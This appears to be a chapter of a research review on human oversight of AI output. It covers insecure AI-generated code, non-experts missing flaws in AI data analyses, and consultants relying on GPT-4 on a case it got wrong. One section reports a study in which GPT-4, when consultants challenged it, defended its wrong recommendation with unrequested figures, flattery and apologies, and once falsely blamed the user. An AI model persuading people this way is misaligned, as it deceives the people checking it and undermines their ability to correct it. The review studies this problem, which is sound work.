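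Models now often do better in this area than the human-written code that programmers used to copy. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) compares code from several language models with answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The gap was widest for password hashing, where the models scored near the top for security and the human answers scored at the bottom. A typical human answer had many votes because it was old, and it used a fast general-purpose hash, a practice that experts have since abandoned. The models did worse than the human answers on some other tasks.

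The lower rate of insecure password storage among Gemini users is consistent with this, though Gemini's first answer was not always safe. One developer in the study by Jost and colleagues reported that Gemini's first version of the login code stored passwords as plain text. That developer knew about password storage and tested each step, but someone without that knowledge would have seen a working login page.

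Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, revisited password storage with AI assistants such as ChatGPT in a qualitative lab study of 21 participants. They examined whether developers still need explicit instructions to think about security, and whether AI assistance supports or undermines secure practice. The design suits questions about how developers reason and behave, but the sample is too small to estimate how much an assistant changes the rate of insecure storage.

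### How developers rated their own code

After each task, Mousavi and colleagues asked the developers how strongly they agreed with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". No solution was fully secure, so by the researchers' standard everyone who agreed was wrong.

| Task and condition | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSSE with Copilot | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JSSE without Copilot | 17 | 2 | 3 |
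| OAuth with Copilot | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| OAuth without Copilot | 14 | 3 | 5 |

Developers using Copilot were less likely than those without it to call their JSSE code secure, but more likely to call their OAuth code secure. Across both tasks, developers called their code secure in 31 of 44 cases both with and without Copilot. These professionals overrated their code about as often without AI as with it.

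The right-hand column shows a hint of an effect. Copilot users said outright that their code was insecure three times, against eight times without Copilot. Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect, but with 22 people in each group, only a very large difference would have been significant. In the JSSE task, three of the 22 people without Copilot said their code was insecure. If one Copilot user said so, that number would have had to be seven for Fisher's exact test to give p below 0.05. The OAuth comparison is also less informative because more than half of the people without Copilot had no fully working program, which is an obvious reason not to call it secure.

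A single agreement question is also a crude measure of confidence. Developers may interpret "securely" differently, some as free of any flaw and others as good enough for a short exercise. Freelancers who have just delivered paid work may be reluctant to call it insecure. Because every solution had flaws, it is impossible to tell from the ratings whether people felt surer when their code was better, which matters most to anyone using confidence to judge quality.

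Jost and colleagues found a similar pattern. Developers rated the security of their own solution at 5.23 on average without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini, apparently on the same 1-to-7 scale as the study's questions about trust. These are high ratings for programs that avoided only about two of the five flaws. The researchers did not test whether the groups differed. The paid Gemini group also had the best security scores, so its extra confidence, if real, may be justified.

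It is unclear whether experience protects people from this error. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (*From Prompting to Verification*, 2026) note that nobody has directly measured how the gap between confidence and code quality varies with experience in AI-assisted coding.

The table below compares the experiments. The last column has entries only for the three experiments where self-rated security can be compared between people with and without AI.

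| Study | Participants | AI model or tool | Security of the code with AI | Self-rated security with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | codex-davinci-002 | Worse on most tasks; some comparisons significant | Higher among people whose code was insecure |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | code-cushman-001 | Fewer severe bugs per line, slightly more per function | – |
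| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly graduate students | GitHub Copilot | Almost the same overall; better on the harder problem | – |
| Jost and colleagues | 159 developers | Gemini, free and paid | Slightly better; not significant | Slightly higher; not tested |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | GitHub Copilot with GPT-4o | No secure solutions with or without AI | Same share claimed security; fewer admitted insecurity, not significant |

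None of the other experiments confirms that an assistant makes programmers more overconfident, but they do not refute it either. Perry and colleagues found the effect among people whose code was insecure, and the other experiments had samples too small or measures too coarse to rule out a moderate effect.

### Asking the assistant for a security review

Only two of the 44 Java developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. Another five mentioned it, but only in words copied from the task description. One of the two asked Copilot to review a working OAuth function for security and finished without acting on its several recommendations, which included safer credential storage. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot's first answer still had all three of the JSSE flaws and accepted any certificate, though it came with advice to replace that part before real use. Copilot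 corrected the certificate problem when the developer asked it to double-check.

Mousavi and colleagues then tried a similar request by reopening the 38 Copilot conversations that were still available and adding one message to the end of each: "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices". In the JSSE conversations, Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 outdated or unspecified protocol versions and the one case in which the program accepted any certificate. It added the missing hostname check in 42% of cases. In 45% of the rest, it only advised the user to add the check. About a third of the programs therefore got neither the check nor a warning about it.

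The request helped less with OAuth. Copilot advised against leaving secrets in files but could not undo the developer's decision to put them there. For access tokens, which let a program into the user's account, it suggested hidden files or stricter file permissions, which the researchers considered inadequate. It did not mention the missing "state" parameter, which lets a program check that a reply belongs to the request it sent, or PKCE, a method of proving that the program collecting an authorization code is the one that requested it.

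A non-expert could make such a request too, since it requires no security knowledge. On the protocol error, the model could evidently provide the safer setting and only needed to be asked. But a non-expert who reads a confident list of improvements to OAuth code cannot tell that it leaves out two standard protections. The researchers also sent the requests and read the replies themselves, so the results show what Copilot could offer, not what developers would do with it. The one developer who received such advice on OAuth ignored it.

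### How often models write vulnerable code

The best-known figure comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), in which Pearce and colleagues had Copilot write 1,689 programs and found vulnerabilities in about 40% of them. They chose situations relevant to a published list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, so the 40% applies to tasks where vulnerabilities are easy to introduce. Sandoval and colleagues cite a study that used HumanEval, a set of general programming exercises, and found certain weaknesses in only about 2% of Copilot's answers. The two studies used different scanners, but the difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap.

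Other figures vary just as widely. Mousavi and colleagues cite a study of code that developers wrote with three AI tools and published on GitHub, where about 30% of the snippets had security weaknesses. In their own earlier test of ChatGPT on 48 Java tasks involving security libraries, about 70% of the answers misused the library. A vulnerability rate for the kind of program being reviewed is therefore much more useful to a reviewer than a general rate.

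Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, looked at programs that an office worker might request. They asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini for scripts to collect product prices from a website, send emails from a template, and sort files into folders. They then asked Claude Code to list up to five vulnerabilities in each of the nine scripts. It listed 45, the maximum, so the total reflects the limit at least as much as the scripts. A model asked for vulnerabilities may also list trivial ones. The researchers kept the findings as Claude Code gave them and, after merging duplicates, had 17 kinds of problem, ranging from unsafe handling of file paths to leftover code that did nothing.

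Their study still illustrates how easily an unreviewed script can create risk, since such scripts often run with all the permissions of the person who starts them, but it does not give a vulnerability rate. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* supports the more limited claim that code from recent models can be much safer than popular human answers on one task and less safe on another. None of these figures measures the coding agents of late 2026, which plan, run and revise whole programs. To measure those, researchers need to give agents realistic projects and test the results with attacks as well as ordinary inputs. They should count working code separately from code that is also secure.

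### What better models change

Better models can make accepted code safer even if reviewers get no better at finding flaws. The hypothetical reviewer accepted three quarters of all programs, whether flawed or sound, so 40% of the accepted programs were flawed, the same share as before review. If only 5% of a better model's programs were flawed, the share among accepted programs would also fall to 5%, but the reviewer would still accept three quarters of the flawed ones.

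Such progress would also make people's confidence look more justified. Developers in the Java experiment said their solutions were secure in about 70% of cases, which would have looked slightly cautious if 90% of the solutions had been secure.

A lower rate of flaws does not guarantee fewer flaws in total. If volume grew eightfold, as Anthropic reports for its typical engineer, while the share of flawed programs fell from 40% to 5%, reviewers would have to find 40 flawed programs among 800 instead of 40 among 100, which would be harder.

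The flaws that remain may also be the ones that reviewers know least about. In the Gemini experiment, 19 developers said they had taken measures against SQL injection, and that flaw was less common among people with AI. Only four said they had done anything about cross-site request forgery, which affected almost every program in all three groups. Copilot's security review likewise fixed the outdated protocol but overlooked the OAuth protections that no developer had included. Two studies cannot establish a general rule, but one is plausible because models learn from published code. A precaution that most programmers neglect is likely to be missing from the model's code, and reviewers are unlikely to check for it.

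## Non-programmers checking AI data analysis

The developers who left out the hostname check could have read the code, but a sales manager who asks an AI system to analyse a spreadsheet may get only a few paragraphs about the method and the result. The manager's ability to catch a mistake depends on whether it is in the code or the method.

### What a description hides

Suppose the manager asks which price between $800 and $1,200 would bring the highest sales. The system replies that it tested prices from $800 to $1,200 in steps of $100. The program behind the reply contains this line of Python:

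```python
for price in range(800, 1200, 100):
```

In Python, `range` stops before its second number, so the program tests $800, $900, $1,000 and $1,100 but not $1,200. This is a code error because the method is sound but the program doesn't carry it out. The manager couldn't find the mistake by reading the description, because the description matches the plan.

An approach flaw is a mistake in the plan itself. If the plan is to test only $1,000, an accurate description will include that choice, and anyone who remembers the question can object to it.

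Virk and Liu corrected the descriptions by hand and tested only whether people could catch approach flaws. Their model, Llama 3.1 70B, rewrote each program until it ran without crashing, but a program can run and still contain code errors, as the loop above does.

An AI's description of its analysis can mislead the reader. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) used real answers from OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a tool that writes and runs analysis code. In one answer, the AI mentioned bad values in a column of film budgets but did not exclude them from the calculation. Someone who read only the explanation could easily assume the AI had excluded them.

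### Eight analyses of television sales

Virk and Liu wrote eight questions about 27 weeks of marketing and sales data from a fictional television company. Some asked the AI to choose a model for predicting sales or to find the settings that would maximise them. Others asked why sales peaked on certain dates or how discounts affected them. The researchers had identified at least one flaw in each of the AI's answers.

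The researchers recruited ten marketing and sales professionals through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and gave them more encouragement to look for errors than most managers get at work. A highlighted note on each task warned that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. The pay was $8, with another $6 for the three best performers.

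Even so, participants did not catch any flaw consistently. Only one person noticed many of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision. For example, when the AI looked for the settings that would maximise sales, it considered only levels of advertising and other factors that the company had used before. Nobody pointed out that the company could spend more on advertising than it ever had, although noticing this requires no knowledge of statistics.

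Some participants discussed the method only in general terms. One marketing associate saw no "obvious deficiencies" in an analysis that compared two models and chose the one with the lower mean squared error, about 134 million. The square root of that figure, about 11,600, is roughly the typical error in predicted sales. That is small if sales usually run into the millions but very large if they are around 20,000. The explanation showed only that one model's error was lower than the other's, and a reader needs no technical training to ask whether it was low enough. A chief marketing officer came closer to this objection, complaining that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

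Other objections were mistaken. For example, a real estate manager wanted the AI to use more of the data for testing the model than for training it, which would leave too little for training.

Virk and Liu report that 72.2% of the flaws people identified involved technical content, 33.3% involved marketing knowledge and 40.7% required neither, with some flaws in more than one category. They take this as a sign that people without technical training can assess technical material. But the percentages cover only the flaws people noticed. If most of the flaws present were technical, even a weak reviewer's list would be mostly technical. The percentages also don't fit the reported total of 79 flaws, although all three would fit a total of 54.

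### One price instead of a range

The analysis that tried only $1,000 was one of the eight. Suppose the company sells 1,000 televisions in an average week, and the model predicts sales of 1,040 at a price of $1,000 and 1,150 at $850. A sound analysis would compare predicted sales at many prices and show an increase of at least 150 at the best one. An analysis that tries only $1,000 would show an increase of 40. Even if that prediction is accurate, the company would conclude that price hardly matters.

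Five of the ten participants noticed that the AI had tried only one price. Virk and Liu suspected that long paragraphs were hiding the AI's decisions, so they ran a second survey, with 18 professionals, in which the explanations set out the method in separate steps. Because they also suspected that readers accept a decision when they can't think of another option, they listed two alternatives for each step in half of the explanations. Each participant judged four analyses with alternatives and four without, so nine people saw each version of each analysis.

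| Format of the explanation | Noticed that the AI tried only one price |
|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

The separate steps probably helped by making the choice of price stand out, while the alternatives surrounded it with technical text again. But the samples are tiny, and chance could explain either difference. Fisher's exact test gives p of about 0.14 for paragraphs against steps, and 0.13 for steps with and without alternatives. The second survey also used new AI answers, so the wording changed along with the layout. The choice of price was also the only flaw that the separate steps made much easier to notice.

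Many of the alternatives were hard for a marketer to assess. One was support vector regression, a different kind of prediction model, with a note that it could handle extreme values better but might be harder to interpret. Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical. Only some participants recognised when an alternative was better than the AI's choice, and neither work experience nor time on the task explained the difference.

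On four of the eight tasks, however, people who saw alternatives found by far the most flaws. The alternatives did not point to most of these flaws. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing alternatives may have prompted people to think harder about the whole analysis, but they describe this as early evidence.

### Why omissions are harder to notice

Participants flagged explicit mistakes more often than omissions. The AI's first task was to add variables that help predict sales, and nobody in the first survey named a variable it should have added. Most people also missed that the AI had explained sudden peaks in sales without considering the season.

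Omissions are harder to notice than explicit mistakes, which are there in the text for the reader to question. To notice an omission, the reader has to work out what a good analysis would contain and compare that with the explanation, which can take almost as much knowledge as doing the analysis. Marketers presumably know that holidays affect sales, but they may not think of holidays while reading about variables and correlations. Virk and Liu likewise attribute many of the misses to the difficulty of applying familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar technical setting.

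Gu and colleagues noticed that participants often found errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions, which fits this account. In a task about hotel rankings, the AI wrote that it was assuming a column called "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year. The column held something else, and two participants questioned the assumption. If the AI had not stated it, they would have had to discover it from the code or the data. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the stated assumptions may not be the only reason.

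Every analysis leaves things out, so the number of omissions also depends on what the researchers think an analysis should include. A longer list of omissions makes reviewers look worse. Virk and Liu did not class the missing holidays as a flaw that would directly cause a bad decision, so failing to notice that they were missing was less serious than overlooking the single price.

### How people with more experience of data do

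Virk and Liu did not ask data scientists to judge the same eight analyses, so their surveys cannot show how much of the failure came from a lack of expertise and how much from flaws that almost anyone would miss. Because every analysis was flawed, the surveys also cannot show how often people would wrongly reject a sound one.

The surveys also did not measure how confident people were when they missed flaws. Virk and Liu argue that overconfidence can't explain the failures, because they warned people about mistakes and paid them to find some. But someone can believe that the AI often makes mistakes and still feel sure that a particular answer is correct.

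Gu and colleagues give a rough idea of how well more experienced people check AI analyses. They recruited 22 employees of a large software company who analysed data as part of their work, though 13 of them described themselves as no more than "somewhat comfortable" with programming. Each judged one to four analyses and could see the AI's explanation and code, the original data, and tables showing the data after each major step. Eight of the ten analyses were wrong, because the researchers had picked mostly questions that the AI failed.

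Most participants started by following the AI's procedure and often turned to the data once something looked odd. Catching some of the errors required no programming. One person saw *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. Another investigated because 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot". A third noticed that a ranking of Nivea products omitted the brand "Nivea Men", which appeared in the data tables. Virk and Liu's participants read only descriptions and had no data tables to check.

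Gu and colleagues report no detection rate, but they list the steps of all 52 reviews. In 28 of the 39 reviews of a wrong analysis, the reviewer noticed a possible problem. In the other 11 (28%), the reviewer noticed none, despite working with data, having the code and knowing that the task was to look for errors. Reviewers also noticed a possible problem in 6 of the 13 reviews of a correct analysis. Reviewers could notice a problem and then dismiss it, or notice the wrong one, so these figures are not a miss rate and a false alarm rate.

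One of these reviews shows how a careful check can fail. The question was how many items bought in November were later returned. The AI counted every unit, but the company wanted the number of different products. A program manager with ten years' experience went through the original data, used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, and accepted the analysis when the result matched. The manager's expected answer contained the same mistake because it was partly based on the AI's work.

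Another participant, a finance manager, checked a table by seeing whether its percentages added up to 100. The AI had calculated the percentages by row instead of by column, so each row added up to 100 when each column should have. Percentages can add up to 100 even when the AI has divided by the wrong number, and the researchers recorded no sign that the manager noticed a problem.

### Consultants doing data scientists' work

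People without technical training can also use AI to do the analysis themselves, which gives them more chances to test it. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues studied this in 2024 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*. They randomly gave some consultants ChatGPT with GPT-4 and a short training session, while the others learned to use Google and websites such as Stack Overflow. Several of the researchers worked for BCG and one for OpenAI.

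Each consultant got two of three tasks, chosen at random, and had 90 minutes for each. One task involved cleaning and combining two datasets in Python, one tested statistical understanding, and one involved predicting the results of football matches. In total, 487 consultants submitted work for both tasks, and 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI to provide a benchmark. The table shows how far each group fell below the data scientists' average, in percentage points.

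| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 |

The impressive coding scores measure the share of steps that consultants got right, weighted by difficulty. The task had one correct final answer, a list of the five customers with the highest average cost. Of the consultants who submitted work, five of the 167 with ChatGPT got the list right, and none of the 133 without it did. Wiles and colleagues had planned to grade the final answer but graded the steps instead because so few people succeeded. In its own article on the experiment, BCG answers the question of whether AI can expand workers' capabilities with "an unequivocal yes", which is hard to reconcile with five correct lists.

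The statistics task comes closest to reviewing because it included finding mistakes in an AI-written plan for predicting whether couples would take out a mortgage. It also included interpreting graphs and calculating probabilities. ChatGPT raised scores by about 31 points for consultants who had never coded and by about 16 for competent coders. This suggests that people may be able to use AI to help check AI analysis, a possibility Virk and Liu did not test. But the score combines all the questions, so it doesn't show how many of the planted mistakes people missed.

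Afterwards, consultants answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and those who had used it earlier did no better overall than those who had not. They had probably not learned enough to check the next analysis alone. They had also become more overconfident in the AI's ability. On four problems that GPT-4 almost never solves, such as choosing the best next move in tic-tac-toe, their confidence that it would succeed was 5 to 10 points higher than the other group's. This result covers only confidence in the AI, because Wiles and colleagues did not ask consultants how good they thought their own work was.

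### Data scientists as the non-experts

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports another workplace experiment, in which data scientists were among the people working outside their field. Employees at IG, a British financial trading company, were asked to outline and then write an article for the company's website. The participants were 12 web analysts who regularly wrote such articles, 26 marketing specialists who did not, and 40 technology specialists, including data scientists and software developers. Some in each group had an AI tool, and IG executives rated the results from 1 to 5.

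With AI, all three groups produced outlines of similar quality, averaging between 4.05 and 4.18. The articles they wrote with AI differed more. Web analysts averaged 3.96 and marketing specialists 3.92, but the technology specialists scored about half a point lower. Published accounts differ on their exact score. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without it, while Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, gives 3.42 with AI. On the first set of figures, AI did not improve the quality of their articles. Across all groups, writing took an average of 22 minutes with AI and 87 without it.

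The researchers' interviews suggest why. *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that technology specialists often made the AI's text worse. They cut articles below the length that helps a page rank in search results and removed invitations to customers that they thought unnecessary. One data scientist did not understand the AI's suggested openings and "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing'". According to Harvard Business Review, many others simply pasted in what the AI wrote.

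None of these accounts includes a score for an unedited AI article, so it is unclear how much damage the edits did. The comparison with experts also rests on only 12 web analysts, divided between those with and without AI. Writing an article is also a different job from checking an analysis. Still, the technology specialists were used to careful, logical work, and that was not enough for them to know which sentences a marketing article needs.

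### Which flaws domain knowledge can catch

Domain knowledge is most useful for judging an analysis's inputs and outputs. A marketer can object to a model that treats a competitor's advertising as something the company can adjust, and an airline employee can tell that a daily total is too high. Neither needs to follow the calculation. The table sorts some of the flaws described in this section by the knowledge that could expose them.

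| Flaw | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| Explains sales peaks without considering holidays | Marketing knowledge |
| Tests one price when the question gives a range | Comparing the answer with the question |
| Looks for lasting effects on sales using only same-week figures | Statistical knowledge |
| Assumes that every extra discount has the same effect | Marketing or statistical knowledge |
| Leaves out the last price because of how `range` works | Reading the code or testing it |

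Whether a marketer notices the discount flaw can depend on how the model is described. Marketers know that promotions bring diminishing returns, so a second round of discounts usually adds less than the first. The AI used a linear model, which assumes that each extra unit of discount changes sales by the same amount. A marketer who reads only "linear model" may not realise that it contradicts what they know. If they were told that the model assumes doubling a discount doubles its effect on sales, they could reject that assumption without learning any statistics.

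## Professionals accepting wrong answers from AI

The marketers who judged the television analyses often didn't know enough statistics to see what was wrong. But professionals also accept wrong answers from AI on work they know how to do. In a 2023 experiment at BCG, 84% of consultants working without AI solved a business case, compared with only 65% of those who could use GPT-4.

### A business case that GPT-4 got wrong

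*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) calls a task "outside the frontier" if a model does it badly even though people see it as no harder than tasks the model does well. The paper describes the frontier as jagged because a model's abilities don't follow human ideas of difficulty. Two steps in the same project can fall on opposite sides of it.

Of the 758 consultants in the experiment, 373 worked on a case that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4's capabilities. Using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders, the consultants had to tell the chief executive of a fictional company which of its brands had the most potential for growth and suggest how to improve that brand. The spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion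 even with the instructions, data and interviews in its prompt.

An invented example shows how such a trap can work. Sales of Brand A rose from $40 million to $50 million in a year, while sales of Brand B rose from $40 million to $44 million. Brand A looks like the obvious choice, but a sales manager mentions in an interview that $9 million of its sales came from a one-off order. Without that order, Brand A grew by only $1 million, compared with Brand B's $4 million. An AI system could summarise the interview accurately and still recommend Brand A if it didn't connect the manager's remark to the sales figures in the spreadsheet.

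The consultants first solved a similar case, about sales channels, without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do the brand case with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it effectively. Unlike the students in the Stanford experiment, the consultants faced a penalty for doing badly. The bottom 5% lost a form of recognition that affects annual bonuses, while the company praised the top 20% to their supervisors.

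### How many consultants solved it

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time in seconds | 2,260 | 1,853 | 1,571 |
| Coherence, from 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

In the control group, 84.5% of answers were correct. The share was 13.9 percentage points lower with GPT-4 alone and 24.5 points lower with GPT-4 and the overview. These two differences average about 19 points, but in their abstract Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that people using AI were "19% less likely to produce correct solutions". A 19% relative fall from 84.5% would leave about 68% correct. Only 65% of the people with GPT-4 were correct, a relative fall of about 23%. The wording is especially easy to misread because the abstract also gives a relative figure for another part of the experiment, in which AI users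 completed "12.2% more tasks".

The percentages correspond to 20 wrong recommendations from the 129 people without AI (16%) and 85 from the 244 people with it (35%). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Even for GPT-4 without the overview, where the difference was smaller, the counts give a p-value of about 0.01 (the article reports 0.002).

At the control group's error rate, about 38 of those 85 people would have got the case wrong anyway, so GPT-4 probably caused about 47 of the wrong answers. Most people with GPT-4 still got the case right, so they must have either questioned its conclusion or never relied on it.

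This is good evidence of overreliance, but it doesn't show overconfidence. The article reports whether consultants were correct, how long they took and how coherent their recommendations were, but not how sure they felt. A consultant who finished early may have been certain of the answer, or may have had doubts and decided that GPT-4 had probably read the interviews more carefully.

### Why training in prompting may have hurt

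The consultants trained in prompting did worst, which is a problem for companies that see training as the remedy for misuse of AI. They were also the fastest, finishing in about 26 minutes on average, compared with 31 for people who had GPT-4 but no training and 38 for people without AI. They may have relied on the tool for more of the work and spent less time with the interviews. They could also have learned from the training to blame bad answers on bad prompts, and so assumed that a good prompt would produce a safe answer.

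The published results don't directly support either explanation, and the gap of about 11 points between the two GPT-4 groups is itself uncertain (p = 0.08). There is stronger evidence for the difference in time (p = 0.02).

The same overview helped on tasks that GPT-4 could do. The other 385 consultants worked through up to 18 steps to develop a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. Graders gave the work an average of 4.4 out of 10 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the overview. People with AI also completed 12% more of the steps and worked about 25% faster. Designers with footwear experience later regraded the answers and found an even larger improvement. So a company that tested its training only on tasks like these would have concluded that the training worked.

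### Wrong answers that read better than right ones

Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked other BCG consultants and some business students to rate the recommendations for clarity, persuasiveness and coherent reasoning. The graders, who did not know which brand was correct, gave higher scores to recommendations written with GPT-4, including the wrong ones.

Without AI, wrong recommendations scored 5.3 on average and correct ones 6.0. The researchers estimate that GPT-4 raised the score of wrong recommendations by about 1.8 points without the overview and 1.4 with it, to around 7. So wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 probably read better than correct ones written without it. The estimate is rough because only 20 people in the control group chose the wrong brand.

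GPT-4 could do this because writing a persuasive case for a brand was well inside its frontier, even though choosing the brand was outside it. The consultants gave a manager both the choice and the case for it in one document, and the manager could not tell from the quality of the writing whether anyone had noticed the important remark in the interviews.

This matters most to an independent second reviewer, who sees only the finished recommendation. If that person judges it by how well the argument hangs together, AI makes the mistake harder to catch. But the graders rated coherence and did not decide whether to act on the advice. A manager with real money at stake might ask to see the interviews, and the experiment doesn't show how many would. (How fluent writing affects a reader's confidence is a separate question in psychology.)

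### What happened when consultants challenged GPT-4

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues, studies the conversations of some BCG consultants who did question what GPT-4 told them. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes the task as choosing which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment, which appears to be the same case.

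According to Walsh, 72 consultants tried to check GPT-4's output by asking for clarification, asking for reasons or pointing out inconsistencies. The replies defended the original recommendation, at first with more statistics and analysis. If the consultant persisted, they added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort. Further questions brought a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and friendly language. One reply blamed the user: "I apologize for the confusion — it seems you did not provide any financial data".

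Unrequested material in an AI's answer gives the person checking it more work. A consultant who asks why GPT-4 recommends Brand A and receives five new figures has five more things to verify. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* notes that GPT-4 produced large volumes of data and analysis that nobody had requested.

Accounts of the study differ on its size. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants, exactly the number who had GPT-4 for the brand case. The 72 may be the members of that group who challenged its answer. The number of prompts supports this reading, since the 4,339 logged would average about 60 each for 72 people with roughly half an hour's work, but a more plausible 18 each for 244. If this reading is right, only about 30% of the people with GPT-4 tried to check its output within the conversation. Others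 may have checked it against the spreadsheet or the interviews without typing anything.

Walsh doesn't say how many of the 72 ended up with the wrong brand. They may have done better than consultants who asked nothing, even though the replies were so one-sided. Lifshitz, one of the researchers, tells Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", but to support that claim the study would have to show that the replies changed people's decisions and include a comparison with people who received neutral replies.

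The conversations show that asking GPT-4 to justify itself was a poor substitute for checking the evidence. The model's input for each reply included its earlier recommendation, so the reply was not an independent opinion. Follow-up requests can still help. In the Java experiment, Copilot corrected almost all the outdated protocol settings when asked for a security review. That request named a standard to check against, which a general question such as "are you sure?" does not do.

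### One case and a model from 2023

Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one task outside the frontier. They chose one that consultants were likely to do well and GPT-4 was likely to do badly, and they revised it several times in trials. This makes the experiment a good test of what people do when a model is wrong, but it cannot show how often consultants meet such cases at work, so the 19 points are not an estimate of how AI affects the accuracy of consulting in general.

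The choice of case also affects the size of the harm. If only 30% of consultants could have solved it without AI, GPT-4 could not have lowered the share of correct answers by more than 30 percentage points. Because 84% could solve it, a much larger drop was possible. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance, but the registration did not mention a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail.

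The participants were early in their careers, which may also have affected the results. Across all three groups, consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose the correct brand. More senior people might have chosen correctly more often, though the article doesn't report whether tenure changed the effect of having GPT-4.

The consultants also used an old model, the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. A model that connected the interviews to the spreadsheet would probably have raised the share of correct answers on this case. Repeating the experiment with such a model would be a poor test of overreliance, because accepting the AI's answer would no longer be a mistake. A fair repeat would need a new case that the newer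 model gets wrong and most consultants get right on their own.

Whether it makes sense to accept a model's answers without checking also depends on how good the model is. If a model erred on only 5% of similar cases, someone who copied every answer would make fewer mistakes than consultants working without AI, 16% of whom got this case wrong. But the remaining errors would be hard to anticipate because of the jagged frontier, where the cases a model gets wrong need not look harder than the ones it gets right.

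### Recruiters with good and bad algorithms

A more accurate AI system also gives people less reason to check it. Before the BCG experiment, Dell'Acqua (2022) used a mathematical model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* to argue that better AI can therefore lead to worse decisions.

In a simplified version of the model, a recruiter receives a recommendation that has a chance *e* of being wrong. The recruiter can follow it or investigate, which always reveals the right answer but takes effort that reduces the payoff by *C*. If a correct decision is worth 1, following the recommendation is worth 1 − *e* on average and investigating is worth 1 − *C*, so the recruiter will investigate only when *e* is greater than *C*.

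Suppose *C* is 0.1. If the recommendation has a 15% chance of being wrong, the recruiter investigates and always decides correctly. If a better AI system reduces that chance to 8%, the recruiter follows the recommendation and is wrong 8% of the time. This is sensible for the recruiter, because following is worth 0.92 and investigating is worth only 0.90 after subtracting *C*. But the employer, who doesn't have to make the effort, now gets worse decisions. In the full model, the strength of the recommendation varies between candidates. Overall accuracy falls as the AI improves from useless, then rises as it approaches perfection.

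To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing site. Each recruiter read 44 job applications and decided whether the candidate's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters received a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

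One group had no AI. Two groups received recommendations from prediction algorithms, one about 75% accurate and the other about 85%. A fourth group received recommendations based directly on the candidates' test results, which were always correct. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters how accurate their recommendations were, though he described the perfect ones only as more than 99% accurate. No group used a chatbot that could generate arguments for its recommendations. The recruiters got feedback on the first 12 applications. The analysis covers the other 32 and excludes 19 people who failed an attention check. The table gives approximate averages from Dell'Acqua's estimates.

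| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Always correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Followed the recommendation | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% algorithm spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% algorithm, a clear difference, and followed the recommendation much less often. This fits the idea that people examine work more closely when they know the AI is unreliable. However, they did not open significantly more sections of each application, the study's other measure of effort.

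The evidence that better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also used a score from 1 to 10 that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, so that confident correct decisions scored highest and confident mistakes scored lowest. The group with the 75% algorithm scored about 0.2 points higher on this measure (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). These recruiters may have had a better sense of when they were right, or they may have felt surer in general, which raises the score of anyone who is usually correct. Dell'Acqua does not report confidence separately, so the calibration gap is unknown.

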